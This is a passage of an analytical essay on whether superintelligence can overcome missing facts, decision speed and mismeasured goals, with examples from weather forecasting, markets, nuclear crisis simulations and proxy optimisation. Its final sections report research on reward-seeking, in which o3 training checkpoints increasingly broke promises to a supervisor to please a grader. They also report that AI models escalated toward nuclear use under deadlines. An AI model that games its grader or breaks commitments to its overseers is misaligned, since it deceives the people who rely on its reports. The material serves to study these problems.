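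Vonich and Hakim also challenge the idea that weather can be forecast only about two weeks ahead. Using GraphCast, an AI weather model, they searched for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for dates in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. But the search compared each forecast with the weather that followed, so nobody could have run it at the time. Some of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's mistakes. At four days, the adjusted starting conditions cut GraphCast's error by 62%, but they cut the error of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, by only 21%. The atmosphere may be more predictable than meteorologists thought, but Vonich and Hakim don't yet have a way to use this in real time.

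Sceptics have already been badly wrong about forecasting the weather from past data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ years of observations. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, with far less computing. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is because the training data leave out the small, fast movements of the air, so the models learn how those movements affect large weather systems on average without reproducing the rapid growth of errors they cause.

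*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2026) reports that four recent AI models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, so anyone who used such a model to estimate how far ahead it can forecast might get too high an estimate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that no design can substitute for the information in the training data, and Dominitz and Manski make a similar argument about patients. The history of weather forecasting suggests that chaos does limit prediction, but that people are poor at estimating those limits.

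### Knowledge spread among many people

Some facts are easy to observe but scattered among millions of people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that an economy depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is half empty. He thought this knowledge could not reach a central planner as statistics, because statisticians lump together things whose differences may matter for a particular decision.

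His main example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and everyone who buys tin has a reason to use less of it. They don't need to know why it has become scarce. Each buyer knows something about the alternatives in their own business, so those who can switch easily do so and leave the tin to those who can't. A planner issuing orders could do as well only by finding out how easily every user could manage without tin.

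Some of that knowledge doesn't exist until people act. A food company may not know how much tin it could save until a higher price leads it to test other packaging. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek argued that competition has to discover even which goods are scarce and how valuable they are. The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Hayek's argument implies that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with dispersed information.

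Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI can turn much local knowledge into data and process far more of it than any human planner. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales data. In their mathematical model of a headquarters and its local managers, the business does better with the managers in control of the shops when only they can hold the local knowledge. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, central control becomes more attractive, especially if the shops' decisions affect one another.

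AI could also give local managers knowledge that is now held centrally. Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a company's headquarters often has skills its local managers lack, such as forecasting demand. AI could give those skills to the owner of a single restaurant, who would then need a headquarters less. AI would then improve decisions without anybody gathering all the knowledge in one place.

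Walmart's till records show what customers bought at the prices they faced, but not what they would have bought at other prices. A company can learn some of this by varying its prices at random, but it can't run that test on products that nobody has invented. People may also withhold what they know. If a central system rationed tin by need, every firm would have a reason to exaggerate how much it needed.

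Simulations can easily assume this difficulty away. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), a computational planner beat a simulated market in every test. But the planner had direct access to a table of what each industry needs from the others, which the firms in the market did not use. In a typical run, about 40% of industries also had no firm. Fernández Salguero therefore warns that the result does not show that planning works better in practice.

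### What a more capable system could overcome

None of these limits prevents a superintelligence from making better decisions than people, who face the same limits with less ability. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that a system unable to predict the weather a month ahead could still outsmart humanity. But the limits do mean that intelligence can't make up for every lack of facts. A more capable system would have to get the facts, find good reasons to do without them, or choose plans that don't need them.

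Better experiments are the most promising way to get missing information, and the best models already choose some experiments more efficiently than human experts. A good trial would show which treatment cures more people, but not how any one patient would have done on the other treatment. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 60% of patients recover on A and 70% on B. B might cure everyone A would have cured, plus another 10% of patients. Or it might cure the 40% of patients whom A would have failed, and fail 30% whom A would have cured. Both cases would give the same trial results, but in the second a doctor would badly want to know which patients belong to which group.

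Some experiments are impossible, such as rerunning the last century with lower emissions. Dominitz and Manski note that several climate models fit reasonably well with the one history we have. They doubt that more computing on the same records will identify the right model, and expect any solution to require knowledge of how the climate works. Supporters of superintelligence can fairly reply that they expect it to be good at discovering how things work.

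Finding different data works best when the missing facts already exist somewhere, and it can't reveal a choice that nobody has made yet. In the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey, more than 40% of income reports are missing. More interviews of the same kind wouldn't help, but tax records might. Better sensors and business records can recover some of the local knowledge that Hayek described, and better instruments can extend weather forecasts a little.

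Defensible assumptions can help when data run out, as the 40-point limit did in the hospital example. A system with wide knowledge might spot such assumptions more often than people do. But when no experiment can test an assumption, people would have to judge the system's argument for it, and they might not be able to tell an insight from a confidently argued mistake.

Finally, a good plan may not need the missing fact. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* notes that people cope with the weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever happens. A city can't know whether a storm will hit on a given day next year, but it can build drains that can handle one. A better engineer would design better drains for the same money. The right size still depends on how often severe storms will come, and in a changing climate the city's old records are a poor guide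 to that.

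## When faster decisions are better and when they are worse

Some missing facts turn up if people wait for them, so deciding well includes deciding how long to wait. Supporters of superintelligence expect it to shorten the wait, because computers can think much faster than brains. Critics answer that faster decisions aren't automatically better, and that people make many bad decisions by acting before they have to.

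Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals can't.

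*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of a copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Events outside would seem so slow that, Bostrom writes, a dropped teacup would take several hours to reach the carpet. That is somewhat too long for a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed, since a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes. The mind would have ample time to plan a catch, but it would still need an arm that could reach the cup in under half a second.

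In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) doubted that speed alone could make a mind much better. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He thought the dog's mind might do better if it were cleverly rewired before being sped up. He called a faster mind "weak superhumanity" and a better kind of mind "strong superhumanity".

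Vinge thought weak superhumanity could still be dangerous. He argued that someone locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly would have years to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Speed is a great advantage when both sides understand the task, but it is less clear that speed helps with a task the fast mind doesn't understand at all.

### Turning speed and numbers into quality

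Extra speed produces better results on some tasks. A chess program with more time looks further ahead and finds stronger moves. A theorem-proving system can make hundreds of attempts and keep the one a proof checker accepts. Both depend on a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones.

Even then, speed helps only with a sensible method. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Faster computers have helped, but most of the progress has come from more efficient searching, for example by learning to estimate how good a position is without playing out every continuation.

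Using many copies of an AI system can also improve the quality of decisions. If each copy answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 101 copies will be right about 98% of the time. But if each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, because voting strengthens the copies' existing tendency. Real copies of one model also share many of their mistakes, and if they shared all of them, 101 copies would be no more accurate than one.

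Digital minds have other advantages that grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues list faster reading and writing, faster internal processing, larger working memories, and the ability to move between computers, copy themselves perfectly and share experience. A company could let one system spend a month learning its business, then copy it with its memories and have a thousand experienced workers the next morning. Genewein and colleagues say that running more copies would not make an individual model more intelligent, although a large organisation of copies might be much more capable than any of its members.

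They also caution that shared experience may not teach a system how to make decisions if it only watches recordings of someone else making them. A recording might show that a doctor sent one patient home and kept another in hospital, but leave out how ill each looked. A thousand systems could then study the recording in a second without discovering why the doctor treated the two patients differently.

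Some tasks also benefit more from a faster thinker, and others from more thinkers. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone thinking and typing ten times as fast would find it in about a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do best when they can divide the work, but they lose time communicating. They often bring a wider range of knowledge, though one fast system could also try different approaches in turn.

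A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubts that adding more minds helps science much. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, because the scientific community could not absorb most of what its members produced. Another commenter, who worked on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), instead attributes the decline to harder problems. In that work, the early experiments were simple, and each later one was much harder. A collective of AI systems could probably absorb results better, since its members could share what they learned almost instantly, but it would still face the harder experiments.

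### What "faster" can mean

When people say that AI will make decisions faster, they may mean that it will make the same choice sooner, as when a bank's software approves in one second a loan that a clerk would approve next week. They may mean that it will do more thinking before the same deadline, such as a year's worth of analysis before Thursday's budget vote. Or they may mean that nobody will check the decision, as when a company lets software send payments without a manager's signature.

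Making the same choice sooner helps whenever waiting makes the outcome worse. More thinking usually helps if there is still something to work out. Removing checks saves time but lets more mistakes through, and a company that does this can still truthfully advertise faster decisions.

Suppose a factory machine has stopped and an engineer has to say which of two parts has failed. After one hour she is right 80% of the time, and after 24 hours she is right 95% of the time. A wrong answer costs £1,000 in wasted parts and labour.

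| Decision made | Chance of a mistake | Average cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 hour | 20% | £200 |
| After 24 hours | 5% | £50 |

Waiting saves £150 over 23 hours, or about £6.50 an hour. If the idle machine costs the factory less than that per hour, the engineer should wait. If it costs more, she should decide after the first hour, even though she will be wrong more often.

Whether AI removes this choice depends on why her accuracy improves with more time. If she spends the day reading manuals and comparing the machine's logs, an equally capable AI system that worked 24 times as fast would finish the same analysis and reach 95% accuracy in one hour instead of a day. But if she spends the day waiting for a laboratory to test the machine's oil, and the test takes 24 hours, the faster system would still be right only 80% of the time after one hour, because thinking faster doesn't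 make the result arrive sooner.

In most cases, both thinking and new evidence improve the decision. If 10 of the 15 percentage points come from thinking and 5 from the oil test, the AI system will be right 90% of the time after one hour. Waiting for the test would then save only £50, or about £2.20 an hour. If the idle machine costs £4 an hour, the engineer should wait for the test but the AI system shouldn't. A faster thinker can therefore be right to act on less evidence, even though this may look hasty to others.

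Whether to wait also depends on how much a mistake would cost. If it cost £1 million, waiting the full day would be worthwhile unless delay cost more than about £6,500 an hour.

Similar arithmetic applies to checking. Suppose a reviewer takes two hours and catches half of all mistakes. If the system is right 95% of the time, the review saves £25 on average, so it is worthwhile if delay costs less than £12.50 an hour. If the system is right 99% of the time, the review saves only £5, and the limit falls to £2.50 an hour. The factory should therefore check a more accurate system less, but it has to know how accurate the system is, and it learns that mainly by checking.

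### Slow steps and late results

Thinking is only part of most tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 hours, of which people spend 90 thinking and ten waiting for tests and approvals. If AI does the thinking a thousand times faster, the 90 hours shrink to about five and a half minutes, but the whole task still takes just over ten hours. That is about ten times faster, and even instant thinking could not cut the total below ten hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

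In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, mostly because the company had to make it, give it to thousands of volunteers and see who fell ill. A designer a thousand times faster would have saved less than two days. A better designer might have helped more, for instance by finding a vaccine so effective that a smaller or shorter trial could show it worked.

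Genewein and colleagues list the time that real-world processes take as one of the limits on any superintelligence. Nobody can simulate living bodies, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every experiment, so some experiments have to run in real time. Institutions may then need still more time to act on the results.

Faster thinking also makes the other steps look slow by comparison. In the 100-hour task, tests and approvals originally took 10% of the time. After the speed-up they take 99%, so a manager who wants further gains has almost nothing else to cut. Cutting them is sensible if most of the ten hours is spent waiting for someone to approve a form, but it makes the task more dangerous if most of that time is spent on safety tests.

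Results can arrive late too. Suppose a bank uses AI to revise its lending rules every hour, but borrowers don't start missing payments until 30 days after they take out a loan. The system will make 30 × 24 = 720 decisions before it gets any results from the first. If it wrongly assumes that a new kind of job is secure, all 720 decisions could contain the mistake. A committee that met once a month would make the mistake once, though it might affect just as many borrowers.

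If it plans ahead, the bank can use its speed to compare two rules fairly. It could apply them at random, 360 times each, and start getting results after 30 days. Until then, it could lend only small amounts. Once the results arrived, every copy of the system could be updated within seconds, whereas retraining a bank's staff might take months. But before the results arrived, every copy could be making the same mistake.

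### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

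According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the same company had made a trade at least as large within the previous year. That trade took about five hours, and people did part of the work by hand. This time the company sold in about 20 minutes, without the people who might have noticed the falling price. Investors were already nervous that day, and fewer of them were offering to buy.

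High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program used trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster, even though much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands.

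The E-mini fell about 5% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini sales for five seconds, though traders could still place, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

The five-second pause was too short for a person to work out what was happening in the market, but it was long enough for new buyers' orders to arrive and for other programs to adjust. A pause has to last long enough for the people or programs that are meant to reconsider, so when those are programs, it can be shorter than a person would need.

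Pauses also caused trouble. Automatic safeguards shut down trading systems at many firms, and some staff went back to trading by hand, but they could handle only a few securities. One firm can stop safely, but when many stopped at once, some shares had no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier, some at one cent and others at $100,000.

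Superintelligence might have prevented the seller's mistake, because an intelligent seller would have looked at the price. But Kirilenko and colleagues compared the day with the three before it and found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern even as prices collapsed, so the market could crash without them doing anything unusual. The firms that specialised in buying and quickly reselling never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. More intelligent traders might have seen the danger sooner, but each would also have had a good reason to sell before the others did.

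Everyone could see the results of the fast decisions within minutes, but finding the reasons took much longer. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the release of the full findings to September 30, nearly five months after the crash. An institution that must understand its mistakes before correcting them may therefore learn slowly even when results come quickly.

### Racing to be first

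*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes research by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim on what trading firms gain from speed. In 2010 a private company built a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that cut the time a message took from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Some firms reportedly paid as much as $300,000 a month to use it. Within a few years, microwave towers and lasers carried messages faster than the cable.

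The firms wanted to exploit tiny delays between prices. The E-mini and a fund that holds the S&P 500 shares should rise and fall together, and they do over a minute, but often not over a thousandth of a second. When one rises first, a fast trader can buy the other before its price catches up. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical opportunity lasted fell from 97 thousandths of a second to seven, but the profit from these opportunities stayed the same. Firms were spending more and more to compete for the same profit, and Budish and his colleagues conclude that ordinary investors ultimately bear the cost.

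Faster decisions were better for an individual firm, since a slow firm lost money to its rivals, but most of the spending on speed was wasteful for society as a whole. Hardly anyone outside these firms benefits if a price becomes accurate a few thousandths of a second sooner. Defenders of high-frequency trading say that it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to buy and sell, but this is a weak argument for speeding up trades by so little.

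Budish and his colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, perhaps every tenth of a second. A trader who receives news three thousandths of a second before a rival would then benefit only if it came in about the last 3% of the interval. Otherwise, both traders' orders would make the same batch, and the better price would win. An exchange can impose this because every trade has to go through it.

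### Military crises

A government that reacts too slowly to an attack may lose the weapons it needs to respond, so commanders have a stronger reason than traders to want fast machines. They may also want machines that people can't easily stop. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. Reduced human control would also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

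Payne had three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Twelve of the simulated nuclear crisis games had a deadline, and the other nine were open-ended. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three that had a deadline. Overall, Claude won 100% of its open-ended games but only 33% of those with deadlines, while GPT-5.2 won 0% of its open-ended games and 75% of those with deadlines. Each percentage comes from only a handful of games, and winning a simulated crisis isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. Worryingly, one model that seemed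 passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline.

The deadlines were part of the story and didn't reduce the time the models had to think. The experiment therefore tested how models behave when they believe time is short, rather than the effect of thinking faster. It still bears on how armed forces should test AI advisers, because testing them only in exercises without time limits might reveal very little about the advice they would give in an emergency.

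Payne compares the models' roughly 780,000 words of reasoning, produced over 21 games, with the 260,000 words on record from President Kennedy's committee during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The models averaged about 37,000 words per crisis, shared between two sides, so they may have thought faster than Kennedy's advisers, but they produced far fewer words per crisis. They also never chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, and at most reduced the level of violence, whereas the 1962 crisis ended after both governments gave something up.

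In a real crisis, delay can be useful because it gives other people time to act. Payne included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. A government in that position needs time to explain what happened, and its opponent needs time to decide whether to believe it. Faster thinking by either side wouldn't remove the need for that exchange.

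Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied another weakness, inconsistency, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models each question about nuclear policy five times, shuffling the order of the possible answers. On questions about how far to escalate a conflict, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons.

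The questions had no official right answers, and a model might reasonably give different answers when two options are about equally good. Companies have also released more capable models since. But a leader who asked such a model once and acted on the answer would never learn that it might have answered differently a minute later. Asking five times takes only seconds, so a fast system can make checking easier, though its speed can also tempt people to skip the check. Repeating a question reveals only inconsistency, so it won't catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

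According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the United States and China reportedly reached a broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

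Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Udinmwen also describes the understanding more narrowly, as covering major decisions such as large strikes. A rule that narrow wouldn't affect a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but a rule about every military decision might require a sailor to approve each shot, possibly too late.

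The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved, but can hardly do more than trust the software. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and information the person gets. If both countries followed it, each could take longer to decide without giving the other an advantage, as batch auctions would allow traders to do. But an exchange can impose batch auctions on its traders, while no similar authority can impose a rule on countries at war. Each government would also find it hard to verify whether a person or a program had made the other's decision.

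### When seconds matter

In some emergencies, fast automatic decisions are clearly better. Suppose a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, however good their judgment, will travel about 21 metres before braking and, with typical brakes, hit the child at about 40 km/h. An automatic system that reacts in 0.2 seconds will travel about three metres before braking and stop with about ten metres to spare.

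In an emergency, a car can brake in a fraction of a second because engineers have already worked out when it should, which can take years of testing. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar point about a large shop chain. An employee can react to a thief as quickly as anyone else could, but the company may have spent months deciding on the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

Acting fast can be better even when the action usually proves unnecessary. Suppose that at three in the morning, software detects that a company's computer may be sending files to an intruder. Only 5% of such alarms are real, but a theft would cost £10,000 on average, while disconnecting the computer by mistake would cost £100. Disconnecting it every time costs an average of £95 per alarm in needless interruptions, while ignoring the alarms costs £500. The software should therefore disconnect the computer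 at once, and an analyst can reconnect it in the morning if the alarm was false.

AI can also help defenders before an attack. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. Attackers can use similar tools, and Genewein and colleagues expect that cheaper AI could lead both sides to use far more of it. Attackers may therefore offset some of the defenders' gains, as traders with fast cables offset each other's. But defenders can't opt out, and installing a fix does protect a computer, whereas a cable that is three thousandths of a second faster mostly lets a trader take money from a slower rival.

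Faster decisions are better in an outbreak because infections can grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, a response that stops the growth a week sooner will leave about a fifth as many cases. If officials wait until they are certain, the disease may already have spread too far for the response to work. Closing one school for three days on a mistaken suspicion does much less damage.

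However, the effect of a measure may not show in the number of reported cases for a week or more, because people take time to develop symptoms and get tested. An AI system that changed the rules every day would be reacting to infections that happened before its latest changes. It might keep tightening the rules while an earlier measure was working, then loosen them too far when reported cases fell. Health officials need to act quickly at first and then wait long enough to see whether the measures are working.

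### When each side is right

The factory example gives a general rule. Suppose that waiting for t hours would raise the chance of a correct decision by g, that a mistake costs L, and that each hour of delay costs d. Waiting is better when g × L is greater than d × t.

Faster decisions are better when delay would do more harm than a mistake, as with the suspicious computer. They are also better when people would spend the extra time thinking, because AI could do that thinking without the delay. Faster decisions are worse when a mistake would be very harmful or permanent and waiting would bring new evidence, such as a test result or a reply from the other government. They are also worse when AI can repeat a decision hundreds of times before anyone learns how the first one turned out, unless the early ones are small enough to fail safely.

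When the only advantage of speed is beating a rival, a trader or an army that slows down alone may lose, so each has good reason to want speed. Everyone might still be better off if they all slowed down together. More intelligent machines wouldn't solve this problem unless they also helped people agree on a common limit and check that others were keeping to it.

The rule is harder to use when nobody knows the figures. A factory manager can look up what an idle machine costs, but a president who receives a missile warning doesn't know how likely it is to be false or how much harm waiting another five minutes could do. AI could help before a crisis by working through thousands of possible warnings, while officers, scientists and politicians still had months to examine its proposals and reject the bad ones. It could also look for ways to make waiting safer, such as moving weapons to places where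 they would survive a first attack. A president who knew the country could still respond an hour later would have less reason to decide in five minutes.

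## What happens when the goal is measured wrongly

An AI system that works through thousands of possible missile warnings needs a way to score its proposals, and the score may leave out something important. Step 3 of the argument for superintelligence assumes that decisions that are better by the system's standard are also better for people. That standard is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For instance, patients want good emergency care, but a health ministry can more easily measure how long they wait for it.

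*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI system misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour using a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. By that definition, probably every AI system is at least slightly misaligned. Step 3 depends on how much harm the difference does, and whether a better problem solver increases or reduces that harm.

### Goodhart's law

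The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The later, better-known version of Goodhart's law is simpler, and says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The public services researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the target.

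In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can fail, not all of which involve gaming. A ministry looking for the best hospital might pick one that was merely lucky in the month of the survey. Very short waits might stop indicating good care, since a hospital could get them close to zero by sending people home too early. The ministry might also confuse cause and effect. Good managers shorten waits, but shortening waits by hiring a second receptionist wouldn't improve the managers. The fourth way is gaming, as in the ambulance case, where staff changed their behaviour because they knew about the target.

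Tan (2026) argues in *The sterile society* that the systems that survive competition are the ones most efficient at pursuing proxies. For example, a hospital that refused to keep patients in ambulances might lose funding to one that did.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if every score is right on average, the option with the highest score will tend to turn out worse than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It happens because an option is more likely to be chosen if its score is too high.

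Suppose an AI system compares ten plans that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate falls below 1.5 about 93.3% of the time, but all ten do so only about half the time (0.933¹⁰). On average, the best-looking plan appears to be worth about 1.5. With 1,000 plans, it appears to be worth about 3.2, although it is still worth zero.

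Plans usually differ in value, so suppose the true values vary as much as the errors, again with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of zero. The variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best-looking of ten plans then appears to be worth 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Because true values and errors vary equally, on average half of this apparent value is real, so the plan is worth about 1.1. This is much better than picking a plan at random, which would give zero on average. But if the plan costs 1.5 to carry out, a government that believes the estimate will go ahead and lose 0.4 on average.

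The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their simulations. An obviously superior plan would be chosen whatever the errors were, so its selection is weak evidence that its value was overestimated.

A more capable system could also make smaller errors. If it halved them, the best-looking of ten plans would appear to be worth about 1.7 and really be worth about 1.4, so people would get a better plan and a more accurate estimate of its value. This is a good reply to the claim that the curse alone defeats step 3, but it applies only to errors in predicting what a plan will do. If the score itself is wrong, for example because it ignores pain, better predictions will only help the system find plans that do well on the wrong score.

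### When errors are occasionally enormous

The normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme ones are much more common than that, as they might be if a few plans exploit a loophole in the scoring. Suppose that one plan in 100 has a flaw that adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to its estimate, regardless of what the plan is really worth:

| Plans compared | Apparent value of the best-looking plan, normal errors | Its real value, normal errors | Its real value if one plan in 100 has the flaw |
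|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | About 0 |

With ten plans, the search works almost as well as before, because there is a 90% chance that none has the flaw. If the search covers 1,000 plans, about ten will have it, and the search will almost certainly pick the one with the biggest error. That plan will appear to be worth about 900 but will really be no better than a plan picked at random, so the wider search gives a worse result.

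A powerful search can still find very good options if true values are heavy-tailed and errors aren't. For example, a few research projects may be worth a thousand times as much as the typical one. If scoring errors are rarely that large, a very high estimate is good evidence of a very good project. Whether a powerful search helps therefore depends on whether the best options are more extreme than the largest scoring errors.

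### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines goals that omit something people value. It presents an early theoretical result about an idealised agent and does not test any AI system. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but they give the agent a goal that mentions only some of these attributes. The agent pursues this goal without stopping.

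They proved that people eventually end up below any given level of well-being if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is often true because each extra unit of something is worth less than the last or takes more resources to produce. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring people below that level.

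Their example is a platform that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four scores. Because people's attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. With invented starting scores, and assuming that no score can fall below zero, the results might look like this:

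| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers get what they wanted, because the platform had been neglecting revenue and engagement quality. After the halfway point, the total falls while the proxy keeps rising, so someone who looked only at the proxy would see steady progress throughout. A weaker system that stopped partway would have served the designers better than one that finished.

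The loss in this example is modest because the scores can't go below zero. Losses can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can fall very far, and not every attribute can. A platform can't show fewer than one kind of video, but a system that ignored the safety of a country's water supply could do far more harm. The model also makes every attribute compete with the others, when in practice improving one sometimes improves another. Cleaner air makes workers healthier and more productive, so a government that pursued only economic output might improve people's health for a long time.

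### Siding with the grader

AI companies run into a version of this problem when they use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grade is a proxy for what the developers want. A model might learn to do what they want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act identically, so more training of the same kind would not show the developers which one they have.

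Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's, the preferences were reversed. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing it and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

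They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's behavior came to depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded.

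Højmark and colleagues saw the same trend in trivial choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the o3 versions sided more with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The researchers had also tested the method on models they had trained to please one particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

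These results come from one company's training run, and o3 is now an old model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce it. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

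### Why reward-seeking might spread in training

More varied training may not be a good way to teach a model what people really want. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that uses a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a general habit can carry over from one kind of task to another.

Suppose a company has enough computing power for 1,000 training attempts. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets practice in 100 attempts if the company spreads them evenly over ten kinds, but in only one attempt if it spreads them over 1,000 kinds. The habit of asking what the grader wants is useful for every task, so it gets practice in all 1,000 attempts in both cases.

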